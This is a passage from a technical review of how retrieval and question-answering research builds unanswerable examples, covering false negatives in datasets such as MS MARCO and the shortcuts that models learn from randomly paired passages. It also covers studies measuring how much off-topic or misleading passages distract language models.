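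String matching rejects a passage if it contains the reference answer. Fu and colleagues used it in a second version of their recipe, which searches the pool for the passage that best matches the question's words and skips any passage that contains the answer string. This filter would needlessly reject the Darwin biography and accept the passage that says "12 February 1809." Rajpurkar and colleagues raised the same objection to automatic pairing in general, because the passage may contain a paraphrase of the answer. A filter that searches only for the name Jonathan Cheban would also accept a passage about Scott Disick. Qu and colleagues point out that string matching suits questions with short factual answers but not questions that call for an explanation, which have no fixed string to search for.

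An entailment check tests meaning instead of spelling. The question and its answer are combined into a statement, "Abraham Lincoln was born on February 12, 1809," and a model judges whether the passage implies it. This should get both the Darwin passage and the reversed date right. Cho and Lee used something similar to find repeated facts. They searched for facts close in meaning to the gold one, had a language model decide which were equivalent, and added the passages containing them to the gold set. But these checks still test only for the recorded answer, so they will also miss Scott Disick, and they fail when the recorded answer is wrong.

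A passage paired with a question at random may still contain the answer. One question in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need more than one passage, asks in what year the world's premier ice hockey league was founded. One of the gold passages gives 1997, the year the league's Minnesota team was established. A passage with the correct year, 1917, was included in the data as a negative.

Other filters compare passages with each other. *RzenEmbed* (2025) drops a negative from training if its numerical representation is too similar to the gold passage's. This catches copies, but it can miss a passage that gives the answer while discussing something else. It also discards on-topic passages that have no answer, which are the most useful negatives for training.

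A model can also judge directly whether a passage answers the question. Qu and colleagues used a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and the passage together. It is too slow to search millions of passages but more accurate than a retriever, which processes the two separately. They kept a passage as a negative only if the cross-encoder was confident that it didn't answer the question. However, they trained the cross-encoder using unlabeled passages from the top of a retriever's ranking as negatives, so it learned partly from the kind of bad label it was supposed to remove.

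In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspect that this problem is common. They tested six rerankers, models that reorder a retriever's results, on false negatives that GPT-4o had identified. The best reranker found 64% of the false negatives in HotpotQA and 53% of those in a set of financial questions.

Their own safeguard used two language models. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini read every question with its negatives and flagged possible errors, and GPT-4o rechecked the flagged cases. Three people independently judged 670 of the pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.39 against the human judgements and GPT-4o-mini 0.32, neither of which is very good. Some of GPT-4o's mistakes were too lenient. For a question about which of two magazines, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, is a food magazine, it accepted a passage about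 *Food & Wine*. Model judges can at least detect an answer that isn't among the recorded ones, but someone has to check how lenient they are before trusting their counts.

### When a retriever picks the passage

Researchers often want negatives that resemble the question, so they take them from the top of a retriever's ranking and call them hard negatives. The m/N calculation does not apply to these, because a retriever is designed to rank the passages that answer the question first. If 100 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages answer a question and five of them reach the top ten, a passage drawn at random from the top ten is a false negative half the time.

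Whether anyone notices an answer in a randomly paired passage depends on who labeled the passages. According to *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022), MS MARCO's annotators saw the top ten passages from one search system at Bing and marked the relevant ones. Most questions had only one marked passage, and the annotators never marked any passage as irrelevant. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021) adds that they saw the passages as a list, so they could pick the best one instead of judging each separately. An unlabeled passage in MS MARCO may be one that nobody read, or a good one that an annotator passed over for a better one. Training programs have treated both kinds as negatives.

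The Chinese dataset DuReader-retrieval suggests how much such labeling misses. For its training questions, annotators saw the top five results from one search engine and marked an average of 2.57 relevant passages per question. For the development questions, the dataset's builders collected candidates from more and stronger retrievers, and the average rose to 4.93.

In 2020, Qu and colleagues read the top-ranked unlabeled passages for a sample of MS MARCO questions and judged about 70% of them relevant. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues later ran their model judges over whole training sets. They found at least one false negative among the hard negatives for about a third of the questions in Natural Questions, 6% in HotpotQA and 3% in a set built from scientific papers. For MS MARCO they report 56% in the text, but the counts in their table, 326,301 out of 485,823, give 67%.

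MS MARCO questions had about 25 hard negatives each in that data. If errors were spread evenly, 67% per question would mean roughly 4% per passage, thousands of times the 0.001% in the example of random draws. Qu and colleagues' 70% is higher, probably because they looked only at the very top of the ranking. When Thakur, Zhang and colleagues relabeled the false negatives as relevant and retrained two retrievers, average ranking scores on 16 test collections rose slightly, from 0.508 to 0.515 for one and from 0.504 to 0.518 for the other.

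### The better the retriever, the worse the label

Those studies were about training retrievers, but in October 2026 Kochergin and Konovalov showed that the same missing labels also distort tests of abstention. A convenient way to score such a test is to count a question as unanswerable whenever the retriever returns no gold passage. This rule failed in the glucose meter example, and Kochergin and Konovalov wanted to know how often it fails and whether that depends on the retriever.

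The study ran four retrievers of increasing strength on 858 questions from 211 conversations about subjects such as law, biology and drones. The weakest was a keyword search on the user's latest message. The next added the earlier conversation, the third combined searches that a language model had expanded, and the fourth added a neural retriever. Each returned five passages per question. Two language models, phi-4 and Qwen3-14B, then read the five passages and the reference answer and decided whether the passages supported that answer fully, partly or not at all.

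In this table, precision is the share of questions the gold-passage rule labeled unanswerable that the judge also found unanswerable. It leaves out the "partly" cases.

| Retriever | No gold passage retrieved | Of these, full answer present (phi-4) | Precision, phi-4 | Precision, Qwen3-14B | Precision, blind audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message | 72% | 28% | .68 | .84 | .70 |
| With conversation | 35% | 45% | .44 | .69 | .62 |
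| Expanded searches | 23% | 68% | .18 | .29 | .23 |
| With neural retriever | 18% | 72% | .10 | .21 | .21 |

The answer was usually missing when the weakest retriever failed to return the gold passage. But when the strongest retriever failed to return it, the retrieved passages still contained the answer in about nine in ten of the clear-cut cases. The rule would have rewarded a model for abstaining in all of these cases.

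The blind audit checked the two judges. Claude Opus 5.5 labeled 250 sets of passages in random order, with no indication of which retriever had produced them or whether they included a gold passage. Two runs that followed different procedures agreed on 97% of the sets, and a third run settled the rest. The audit was stricter than phi-4 but found the same decline. It still relies on one model to check others, and that model is from the same family as Claude Sonnet 5, which produced the expanded searches.

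Part of the fall in precision is due to base rates. By phi-4's labels, 386 of the weakest retriever's 858 sets had no answer, compared with 42 of the strongest's. When real failures are that rare, even a modest number of false alarms will outnumber them. To separate this effect, Kochergin and Konovalov subtracted the share of answerable cases that the rule flags from the share of unanswerable cases that it flags. Base rates don't affect this difference, which is 1 for a perfect rule and 0 for a useless one. It fell from .52 to .15, so the rule itself also became less informative.

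When phi-4 found an answer despite the missing gold passage, Qwen3-4B, a small model, could usually answer correctly from the passages. This suggests that phi-4 was not simply giving credit to any passage on the right topic. Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 62% to 67% of these cases, compared with 23% to 30% of the cases where phi-4 had found no answer, and 1% with no passages. The 23% to 30% suggests that phi-4 also missed some answers. This check did not cover the strongest retriever.

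For the third retriever, 41% of the missed answers were in documents that the dataset's builders had chosen as hard negatives for the same question. Another 19% were in the gold passage for a different question in the conversation, 14% were in near-copies of a gold document, and 13% were in another part of the gold page.

The pattern also appeared in MTRAG, a set of conversations with no hard negatives, so hard negatives can't be the whole explanation. Human annotators had marked the relevant passages in MTRAG. Across five retrievers, precision fell from .72 with the weakest to .50 with the strongest. With the strongest, about half of the missed answers were in passages that the annotators had never seen for that question.

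The choice of label can change which method looks best. Under the gold-passage rule, the best predictor of an unanswerable question was the retriever's score, which doesn't involve reading the passages for an answer. When labels were based on content, the answering model's own estimate did better, although the difference was not significant for the two strongest retrievers. Replacing the rule with phi-4's labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 of the 258 comparisons that such a study might report. Kochergin and Konovalov recommend labeling each retrieved set by its content, with judges from more than one model family.

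Kochergin and Konovalov also ran a control that comes close to measuring how often random pairing fails. They gave each question the five passages that the strongest retriever had returned for a question in a different conversation on the same subject, after removing any gold passage for the question at hand. Qwen3-14B found a full answer in none of the 858 sets, and phi-4 found one in 35, or 4.1%. Four smaller judges reported between 7% and 31%, which reflects their leniency more than the content of the passages. Kochergin and Konovalov treat phi-4's 35 as errors too, and correcting for them lowers phi-4's figure for the strongest retriever only from 72% to 70%.

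Even if all 35 were real answers, a rate of 4.1% for five passages would be about 0.8% for one. The rate for truly random pairing should be lower, because passages on the same subject are more likely to answer a question than passages from a mixed pool. But removing the gold passages eliminated one source of answers that remains when passages are shuffled within a single article.

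## What models learn from randomly paired passages

When a program draws passages at random from a large, mixed pool, nearly all of its "unanswerable" labels are right, but a model can still learn the wrong rule from them. A random passage is usually about a different subject from the question, so a model can get these examples right by abstaining whenever the subjects differ, without checking for an answer. Such a model would fail on retrieved passages, which are usually on the right subject.

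The main evidence that this happens comes from two studies of Google's T5 language models, published in 2022 and 2024.

### Training on random passages

For DisentQA, Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues fine-tuned T5, which means that they took a model that had already learned from a large amount of text and trained it further on one task. They began with the Natural Questions examples that have a gold passage and a short answer, and made three more versions of the data by changing the passage:

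| Passage | How they made it | Correct response | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The gold passage, unchanged | The recorded answer | 85,540 |
| Altered | The gold passage, with another name in place of the answer | The new name | 30,653 |
| Empty | No text | "Unanswerable" | 85,540 |
| Random | A passage from a different question | "Unanswerable" | 85,540 |

There are fewer altered passages because the method works only when the answer is a name, such as a person's or a country's. The test set has 1,365 questions, each in all four versions.

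Some of the models gave a single answer, taken from the passage. Others gave two, one from the passage and one from memory. All of them abstained every time the passage was empty. When the passage was random, the share of correct abstentions depended on whether the training data had included altered passages:

| Model | Without altered passages | With altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters, one answer | 27.7% | 99.3% |
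| 11 billion parameters, two answers | 35.6% | 99.5% |
| 770 million parameters, two answers | 63.8% | 98.6% |

The middle column is surprising because a third of those models' training examples were random passages labeled "unanswerable." Neeman and colleagues examined the failures of the large two-answer model, which answered 879 of the 1,365 questions when it should have abstained. In every case, it gave the same answer as both the passage's answer and its own answer from memory. In 176 cases, it had taken that answer from the unrelated passage. In most of the others, it had probably copied its remembered answer into the slot for the passage's answer. When asked who won the women's Royal Rumble wrestling match in 2018, it answered "Naomi" both times. Naomi took part in the match, but Asuka won.

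Altered passages may help because they make memorized answers wrong. With an original passage, a model that ignores the text and answers from memory will often be right, so training rewards this. If the passage has "Brazil" where the model has memorized "Ukraine," it has to use the passage to answer correctly. This would also explain why the larger model did worse without altered passages, since it had memorized more answers. With no passage, a version of the larger model trained to answer from memory got 27.7% of the questions right, compared with 10.3% for the smaller one.

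That 27.7% is identical to the one-answer model's abstention rate on random passages to two decimal places. This may be a coincidence, but the two-answer model's 35.6% is safer to rely on because it matches the count of 879 failures.

Training the models to abstain reduced their accuracy on the original passages only slightly. On these passages, the large two-answer model trained on all four kinds of passage answered 78.1% of questions correctly, compared with 79.3% for a model trained on original passages alone. The second model correctly answered 73 questions that the first did not, and on 8 of these the first had abstained although the passage contained the answer.

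Neeman and colleagues called their way of making unanswerable examples "quite simplistic," because a random passage shares neither topic nor names with the question. They recommended that later work use passages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

### Testing on related passages

Abdumalikov and colleagues ran that test in 2024. They fine-tuned T5 on the original, empty and random passages from DisentQA, leaving out the altered ones. They then had ChatGPT write new passages for the test questions, each one or two sentences long, that looked "factual but could be made up." For each question, they asked for two kinds of passage:

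- One that discusses the question but does not mention the answer. For "Who is the actor who plays King Joffrey?", ChatGPT wrote that the character was a memorable part of *Game of Thrones* and that fans admired the actor's work, without naming him.
- One that mentions the answer but does not discuss the question. The answer is Jack Gleeson, and the passage describes him walking through Dublin with his hood up to avoid photographers, then going home to paint.

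A grounded model should abstain on both. The table shows how often a version of T5 with about 3 billion parameters did so:

| Training data | Random passage | Discusses the question | Mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, empty and random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| The same, plus unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The 770-million-parameter version gave nearly the same results. It scored 98.3%, 0.8% and 78.2% on the three kinds of passage before SQuAD 2.0 was added, and at least 98.5% on all three afterwards.

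### Detecting a change of topic

Abdumalikov and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to recognize that a passage was irrelevant, perhaps because its meaning had little in common with the question's. The training data gave it no reason to learn anything more demanding. Compare a rule that abstains when the topic changes with one that abstains when the answer is missing:

| Passage | In the training data? | Topic rule | Missing-answer rule |
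|---|---|---|---|
| On topic, with the answer | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Off topic, without the answer | Yes | Abstain | Abstain |
| On topic, without the answer | No | Answer | Abstain |

The two rules agree on every training example, so the model could follow either one without error. They disagree only on the last row, where the model's behavior almost always matched the topic rule. SQuAD 2.0 supplies examples like those in the last row, because paid workers wrote its unanswerable questions to fit the paragraph's subject.

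But a pure topic rule doesn't explain all the results. A passage about Jack Gleeson's painting is mostly off topic for a question about King Joffrey, yet the model abstained on passages like this about 30 percentage points less often than on random ones. Part of the reason may be that a passage about the right person is seldom completely off topic, and this one also mentions Gleeson's retirement from acting. Abdumalikov and colleagues suggest that the model was also influenced by a name it already associated with the question, which they explore in a second experiment.

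### Doubts about the fix

The drop from 98.0% to 1.1% is too large for flaws in the test passages to explain. Abdumalikov and colleagues read samples while developing the prompts and measured how often ChatGPT included the names they had asked for. These checks don't guarantee that none of the passages answered its question. But even if a fifth of them had contained an answer by accident, a model that checked for an answer would still have abstained on most of the rest.

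The recovery to 99.9% is less conclusive, because the paper doesn't report how often the retrained model answered correctly when the passage did contain the answer. A program that abstained every time would score 100% on all three kinds of passage. The retrained model didn't always abstain, since it still answered 1.7% of the questions with random passages, but it may have started abstaining on many questions that it used to answer correctly.

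It may also have learned a new shortcut. The paper describes adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions to the training data, but not its answerable ones. If so, every answerable training example came from Natural Questions, and a model could do well in training by abstaining whenever a passage didn't look like one from that dataset. ChatGPT's passages don't, which would explain why the retrained model abstained slightly more often on the related passages ChatGPT wrote than on the random ones taken from Natural Questions. Abdumalikov and colleagues could have ruled this out by having ChatGPT write some passages that answered the question and checking that the model still answered.

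The test passages were also easier than real ones in one respect. The passage about King Joffrey names no actor, so a model could abstain just because it found no candidate. SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs usually contain a plausible wrong answer, as do many retrieved passages.

The two studies also disagree about altered passages. Neeman and colleagues found them essential for abstaining on random passages, while Abdumalikov and colleagues reported that adding them made no difference to abstention in any of their tests. Both studies used the same data, batch size and learning rate. At 770 million parameters, the only model size they share, models trained without altered passages abstained on random passages 63.8% of the time in the first study and 98.3% in the second.

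One difference is that the 63.8% comes from a model that had to give two answers. But that can't be the full explanation, because Neeman and colleagues' large one-answer model did even worse. Another possible cause is that they tested the saved version of each model that did best on original passages. Abstaining is never correct on those passages, so they may have picked versions that had not yet learned to abstain reliably. They also trained each model only once, so chance could have played a part. Neither study settles the matter. The question has little bearing on the topic shortcut, because an altered passage is on topic and does contain an answer, so a model can't learn from it what to do when the answer is missing.

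### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Before either study, Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021) had found in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?* that training on SQuAD 2.0 does not reliably teach a model to abstain on other datasets. They built a small test set called ACE-whQA from sentences in which annotators had marked events, times and places. The questions ask when or where an event happened. Some of the unanswerable ones come with a sentence that mentions a time or place that could be mistaken for the answer. For example, "Where is the loss?" is paired with a sentence about a woman who went to Mexico after losing her seat in an election. Others come with a sentence that mentions no such time or place, as when "When was the arrest?" is paired with "He was arrested for his crimes."

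Sulem and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an earlier Google model, on SQuAD 2.0. It abstained on 78.4% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. On ACE-whQA's unanswerable questions, it abstained on only 20.8% when the sentence contained a rival answer and 28.5% when it did not. The failures without a rival answer are the most serious, because the model gave a time or place when the sentence contained none.

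BERT did much better when it was first trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. After that and the usual training on SQuAD 2.0, the model abstained on 46.4% of the questions with a rival and 75.6% of those without. Merging "implies" and "leaves it open" into one label lowered the rates to 26.0% and 47.2%. The gain therefore seems to depend on the model learning to recognize when a text leaves something open.

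Fu and colleagues later used both test sets to compare sources of negatives. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the original SQuAD alone, with shuffled passages as negatives, or with retrieved ones that shared words with the question. They also trained a model on SQuAD 2.0. All figures are averages over three training runs:

| Negatives used in training | Abstains, SQuAD 2.0 | Abstains, ACE-whQA with rival | Abstains, ACE-whQA without rival | Correct on answerable, SQuAD 2.0 | Correct on answerable, ACE-whQA |
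|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 1.1% | 7.9% | 84.4% | 79.1% |
| Shuffled passages | 3.4% | 46.3% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 43.1% | 68.1% | 86.9% | 79.3% | 59.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0's own | 81.8% | 31.7% | 60.2% | 78.2% | 70.9% |

The SQuAD 2.0 results are the best independent support for the topic shortcut. The test uses real paragraphs and questions written by people, so the results don't depend on ChatGPT's style. Random negatives raised abstention only from 0% to 3.4%, while negatives that shared words with the question raised it to 43.1%.

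On ACE-whQA, however, the model trained on shuffled passages abstained more than the one trained on SQuAD 2.0's carefully written questions. This may be because ACE-whQA's short sentences have little in common with SQuAD's long paragraphs, so a model trained to detect irrelevant passages classifies them as irrelevant even when they contain the answer. The last column fits this explanation, since the model trained on shuffled passages also lost 10 points on questions that the sentence did answer, and the one trained on retrieved passages lost 20.

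Training on negatives also reduced accuracy on SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions, by 0.3 points for shuffled passages and about 6 for SQuAD 2.0's own negatives. Fu and colleagues consider some loss inevitable once a model has learned that it can abstain. The 2024 study did not report this figure, but these results suggest that its near-perfect abstention probably came with some loss of accuracy on answerable questions.

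Fu and colleagues' own method is meant to produce harder negatives without paying people to write them. It blanks out some words in an answerable question, fills the gaps with a language model, and uses the model being trained to classify the new question as answerable or not. A second model, which detects paraphrases, helps filter out doubtful cases. Combined with retrieved passages, the method raised abstention on SQuAD 2.0 from 43.1% to 62.2%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 79.3% to 75.8%.

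### Evidence from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment by fine-tuning a current model on random passages and then testing it on related ones, but several have tested parts of the argument.

Related passages are still harder than random ones for current models, but the gap is much smaller. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5, on 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers had not fine-tuned these models to abstain, only told them to answer from the passages. Each question came with ten passages, none from the part of the legal manual that contained the answer.

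The models abstained 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, and between 73.8% and 76.8% of the time when three retrievers chose passages on related points of law. With a fourth retriever, which returned mostly irrelevant passages, the rate was 90.0%. Some of the related passages may have answered the question, in which case the true gap is smaller. A drop of about 20 points is serious for a legal tool, but it is much smaller than the fall from 98.0% to 1.1%.

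There is also some direct evidence that randomly substituted text is easy to spot. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) took reasoning problems that describe two events and replaced both descriptions with unrelated text. They could distinguish the original problems from the altered ones using the model's internal activity at a fairly early layer, where they think the model could not yet have judged whether the information was sufficient. They concluded that the substitution leaves surface cues in the text, and they relied on human-labeled datasets for their main claims about answerability.

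In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared on-topic negatives with empty ones. They left the language model unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity just before it answers, whether the passage contains an answer. For negatives, one version used SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with their passages, and the other used the same questions with the passages deleted.

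They then tested both classifiers on new questions with their passages in place, and measured how often each ranked a random answerable example above a random unanswerable one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was 94.7% for the classifier built with on-topic negatives and 92.3% for the one built with empty negatives. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 93.4% and 90.4%. The advantage of on-topic negatives sometimes disappeared or reversed when the classifier was built a different way or at a different layer.

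On-topic negatives therefore helped, but a classifier could do well without them. This suggests that language models of this size already largely separate the two cases internally, and that the classifier only has to find the difference. However, a classifier that ranks examples well still needs a suitable cut-off to abstain at the right time. When Zhang and colleagues used the classifiers to decide which of the model's answers to keep, those trained on on-topic negatives led to better overall scores because they kept more correct answers, although they also kept more answers to unanswerable questions.

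The same study found another shortcut in RepLiQA, a set of questions about fictional documents. A classifier given only the word counts of the question and the passage could identify unanswerable questions with about 95% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions), so a high score on that dataset doesn't show that a model has compared the question with the passage.

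Sulem and colleagues' finding that abstention transfers poorly has held up better. Fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 still works well on SQuAD 2.0 itself, where *SAGE-QA* (2026) found that it improved Llama models on both answerable and unanswerable questions. But when Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each of four datasets to judge whether a passage was sufficient to answer a question, its accuracy fell from 91% on the training dataset to 69% on the others. The original model scored 71% without fine-tuning.

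Results varied across datasets. After training on SQuAD 2.0, the model scored lower than the original model on RepLiQA (76% against 87%) but higher on two versions of MuSiQue. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) also reports poor transfer in models that learned to abstain on questions about facts that change over time.

Luo and colleagues got better transfer with a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They averaged the model's internal activity over answerable examples and over unanswerable ones, then used the difference between the two averages to score new examples. The method was 80% accurate on datasets that were not used to compute the averages. The comparison favors it somewhat, because they reset its cut-off for each new dataset, knowing that exactly half the examples were unanswerable. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* used a similar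 method without resetting the cut-off. On unfamiliar datasets, the share of unanswerable questions this method detected fell by an average of 7.4%, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier, although the classifier transferred better to MuSiQue.

A model can also learn a misleading rule from the answerable half of its training data. If every answerable example contains only relevant evidence, a model can learn to abstain whenever it sees irrelevant text without getting any of those examples wrong. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the irrelevant documents from the answerable training examples. The resulting model answered fewer of the questions it should have answered, because it had learned to reject sufficient evidence when it was mixed with other text. Since a retriever nearly always returns some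 irrelevant text along with the answer, such a model would often abstain when it had the evidence it needed.

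## What makes an irrelevant passage misleading

A passage that doesn't answer the question may have no effect on a model, or it may lead the model to give a wrong answer. On-topic passages are more likely to mislead, but they vary a great deal in how often models answer from them. In 2025, Amiraz and colleagues proposed a way to measure this and used it to compare passages from several sources.

### Measuring the distracting effect

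The test gives a model one question, one passage that doesn't answer it, and the usual instruction to answer only from the passage, with "NO-RESPONSE" as the way to abstain. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is then:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

P is the probability that the model gives the abstention response, "NO-RESPONSE." A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so Amiraz and colleagues look up the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE." The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write anything.

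Suppose a model is given the Lincoln question and the passage about Valmiki, and abstains with probability 0.98. The passage's distracting effect is then 1 − 0.98 = 0.02. If the model abstains with probability 0.30 when given the passage about Robert Todd Lincoln instead, that passage's effect is 0.70. Amiraz and colleagues call a passage "hard" if it scores above 0.8 and "weak" if it scores below 0.2, so the Valmiki passage would be weak and the one about Robert would fall in between.

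The score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. If a model reads about Valmiki and answers "February 12, 1809" from memory, the passage gets a high score even though it didn't mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score only to rank passages for the same question. If the model tends to answer a question from memory, the scores of all passages for that question should rise by similar amounts, so their order shouldn't change.

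This is a reasonable defense of comparisons within one question, although a passage about Lincoln's family might prompt the model to recall his birthday more often than a passage about Valmiki would. The defense doesn't justify using the same cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 for every question. If a model knows an answer very well, every passage for that question could count as hard. Amiraz and colleagues ran a better check by also giving the model the gold passage. High-scoring passages reduced its accuracy, which recalling the correct answer wouldn't do.

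The score also depends on how well a model follows instructions. With Falcon-3-3B, a small model, most passages scored near the maximum, mainly because the model often failed to abstain regardless of what the passage contained.

### Finding and writing distracting passages

The simplest source of distracting passages is an ordinary retriever. Amiraz and colleagues searched Wikipedia for each question, removed the passages that contained the answer, and kept the highest-ranked passage that remained. They identified the passages to remove with string matching and an entailment check, but both can miss a correct answer that the dataset doesn't record.

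They also changed the search itself. Their retriever represents each question and passage as a vector, a list of numbers, and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's. The modified version subtracts the answer's vector from the question's before searching:

new query vector = question vector − λ × answer vector

If similarity is the dot product of two vectors, a passage's new score is its similarity to the question minus λ times its similarity to the answer. Say λ is 1, and a passage with Lincoln's birth date has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.6 to the answer. It would score 0.3. The passage about Robert, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.3, would score 0.5 and now rank higher. Amiraz and colleagues settled on a λ of 1. At 0.5, the search returned almost the same passages as before. At 2, it returned passages too far from the topic, and their average distracting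 effect was only 0.08.

Some collections have no distracting passage for a given question, so they also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types. The prompts included these examples for the question "How long is the Amazon river?", whose recorded answer is 6,400 km:

| Type | What the passage does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Gives a similar fact about something else | The Nile is over 6,650 km long |
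| Hypothetical | Gives an answer for other conditions or another time | When the Amazon first formed, it was no more than 500 km long |
| Negation | Gives a wrong answer and says that it is wrong | An article with several inaccuracies put the length at over 8,000 km |
| Uncertain statement | Gives a wrong answer as a guess | Experts in the 1700s estimated the length at around 5,100 km |

None of these passages gives a wrong length for today's river, so a grounded model should abstain on all four. But the passages that Claude wrote didn't always fit their intended type. The recorded answer to a question about who started "roses are red, violets are blue" is Edmund Spenser. The negation passage ruled out Shakespeare and Byron, but it also said that such verses began in medieval French poetry, particularly with Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B answered "Ronsard" because the passage misleadingly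 implied it, not because the model overlooked a negation.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method in *Retrieval-Aware Robustness Evaluation*, deleting the answer from the gold passage and leaving the rest unchanged.

### Which passages distract most

Amiraz and colleagues tested these methods on 4,700 questions from four datasets, using seven Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Among retrieved passages without the answer, the average distracting effect fell steadily from the top of the ranking to the bottom. Reranking the top 20 results raised the average effect in the top five positions.

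They then compared the methods, using one passage from each method for every question. The top irrelevant passage after reranking was the most distracting more often than any other, but for about 48% of questions another method produced a more distracting one. Of the written passages, uncertain statements were the most distracting on average and related-topic passages the least. This suggests that sharing a topic with the question isn't enough to make a passage highly distracting. The more distracting written passages tended to contain something that could pass for an answer to the question.

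Real passages can be very misleading. One question asks when the Japanese cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The correct answer is April 2005, but the retriever found a passage saying that episodes dubbed by the company Funimation aired on the channel on September 29, 2007. The passage has the right series and channel and includes a date, and only the mention of Funimation hints that an earlier version might exist. Its distracting effect was 1.0 for all seven models.

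The passages ranked in largely the same order of distraction across models, with high rank correlations. Amiraz and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model. The scores themselves can still differ widely between models. One written passage says that many people wrongly believe Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" first appeared in the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the question was which film has the song, the passage's distraction score was 1.00 with Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 with Llama-3.3-70B. The 3-billion-parameter models were generally the easiest to distract. All seven models date from 2024, so the similarity in ranking may not extend to the strongest current ones.

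### When the right passage is there too

A distracting passage often appears in the prompt next to one with the answer. Amiraz and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions by giving each model the gold passage alone, with a weak distracting passage, and with a hard one. They tried both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. A weak passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, and a hard one by 5.9 to 11.5. With a hard passage, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%.

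The position of the distracting passage matters somewhat. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen-2.5-7B five passages, one with the answer and four weak distractors. Replacing a weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points in the middle position and about 7 in the last. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) also reports lower accuracy after changing one document in an answerable set to one that lacked the answer or contained a wrong one.

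An influential study from the previous year had compared related documents with random ones. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and gave four small models the gold document plus a growing number of others. The others were either top-ranked documents without the answer or random pages from Wikipedia. These are the accuracy figures for Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model:

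| Documents added | Related, gold next to question | Random, gold next to question | Related, gold farthest away | Random, gold farthest away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 42.8% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 52.2% | 27.5% | 31.1% |
| 14 | 41.2% | 58.6% | 25.8% | 35.3% |
| 18 | 37.8% | 55.9% | 23.5% | 34.7% |

Related documents did more harm than random ones in every row. Surprisingly, accuracy was slightly higher with 14 random documents and the gold document next to the question than with the gold document alone. Another model, MPT, rose from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random documents. But the effect of random documents depends on where the gold document is. When it was farthest from the question, 18 random documents cut Llama 2's accuracy by more than a third.

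The apparent benefit of random documents has mostly not held up. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original results for Llama 2 and MPT, including the harm from related documents, and then changed the conditions. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens and offered "NO-RES" as a way to abstain, and the program cut off every reply after 15 tokens. When the models were given only the gold document, many of their replies were cut short or were "NO-RES," which made the baseline accuracy artificially low.

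Llama 3 was an extreme case, scoring 14.6% under the original prompt with the gold document alone and 68.7% with 12 random documents added. With the gold document alone, most of its replies were placeholder text, such as a blank line with a note to extract the answer.

The benefit of adding random documents disappeared with a suitable chat format, a 100-token limit and a prompt that no longer mentioned length or abstaining. Llama 3 scored 87.0% with the gold document alone and 85.1% with 14 random ones added, and Llama 2 went from 81.3% to 78.9%. Under a different prompt, Qwen2.5 still improved by about 2 points, but the other models didn't. Mazuryk and colleagues didn't repeat the test with related documents under the new conditions, so part of the large drop in the 2024 study might also come from its prompt and length limit.

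*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found a much smaller difference between related and random text. The researchers used 270 questions about long documents such as reports and manuals. They gave each model the right document alone, with two or four related documents, or with the same number of random ones of similar length. They had screened the related documents to make sure none contained the answer.

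| Model | Right document only | Two related | Two random | Four related | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3% | 73.7% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 71.1% |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4% | 73.3% | 72.6% | 68.2% | 70.7% |

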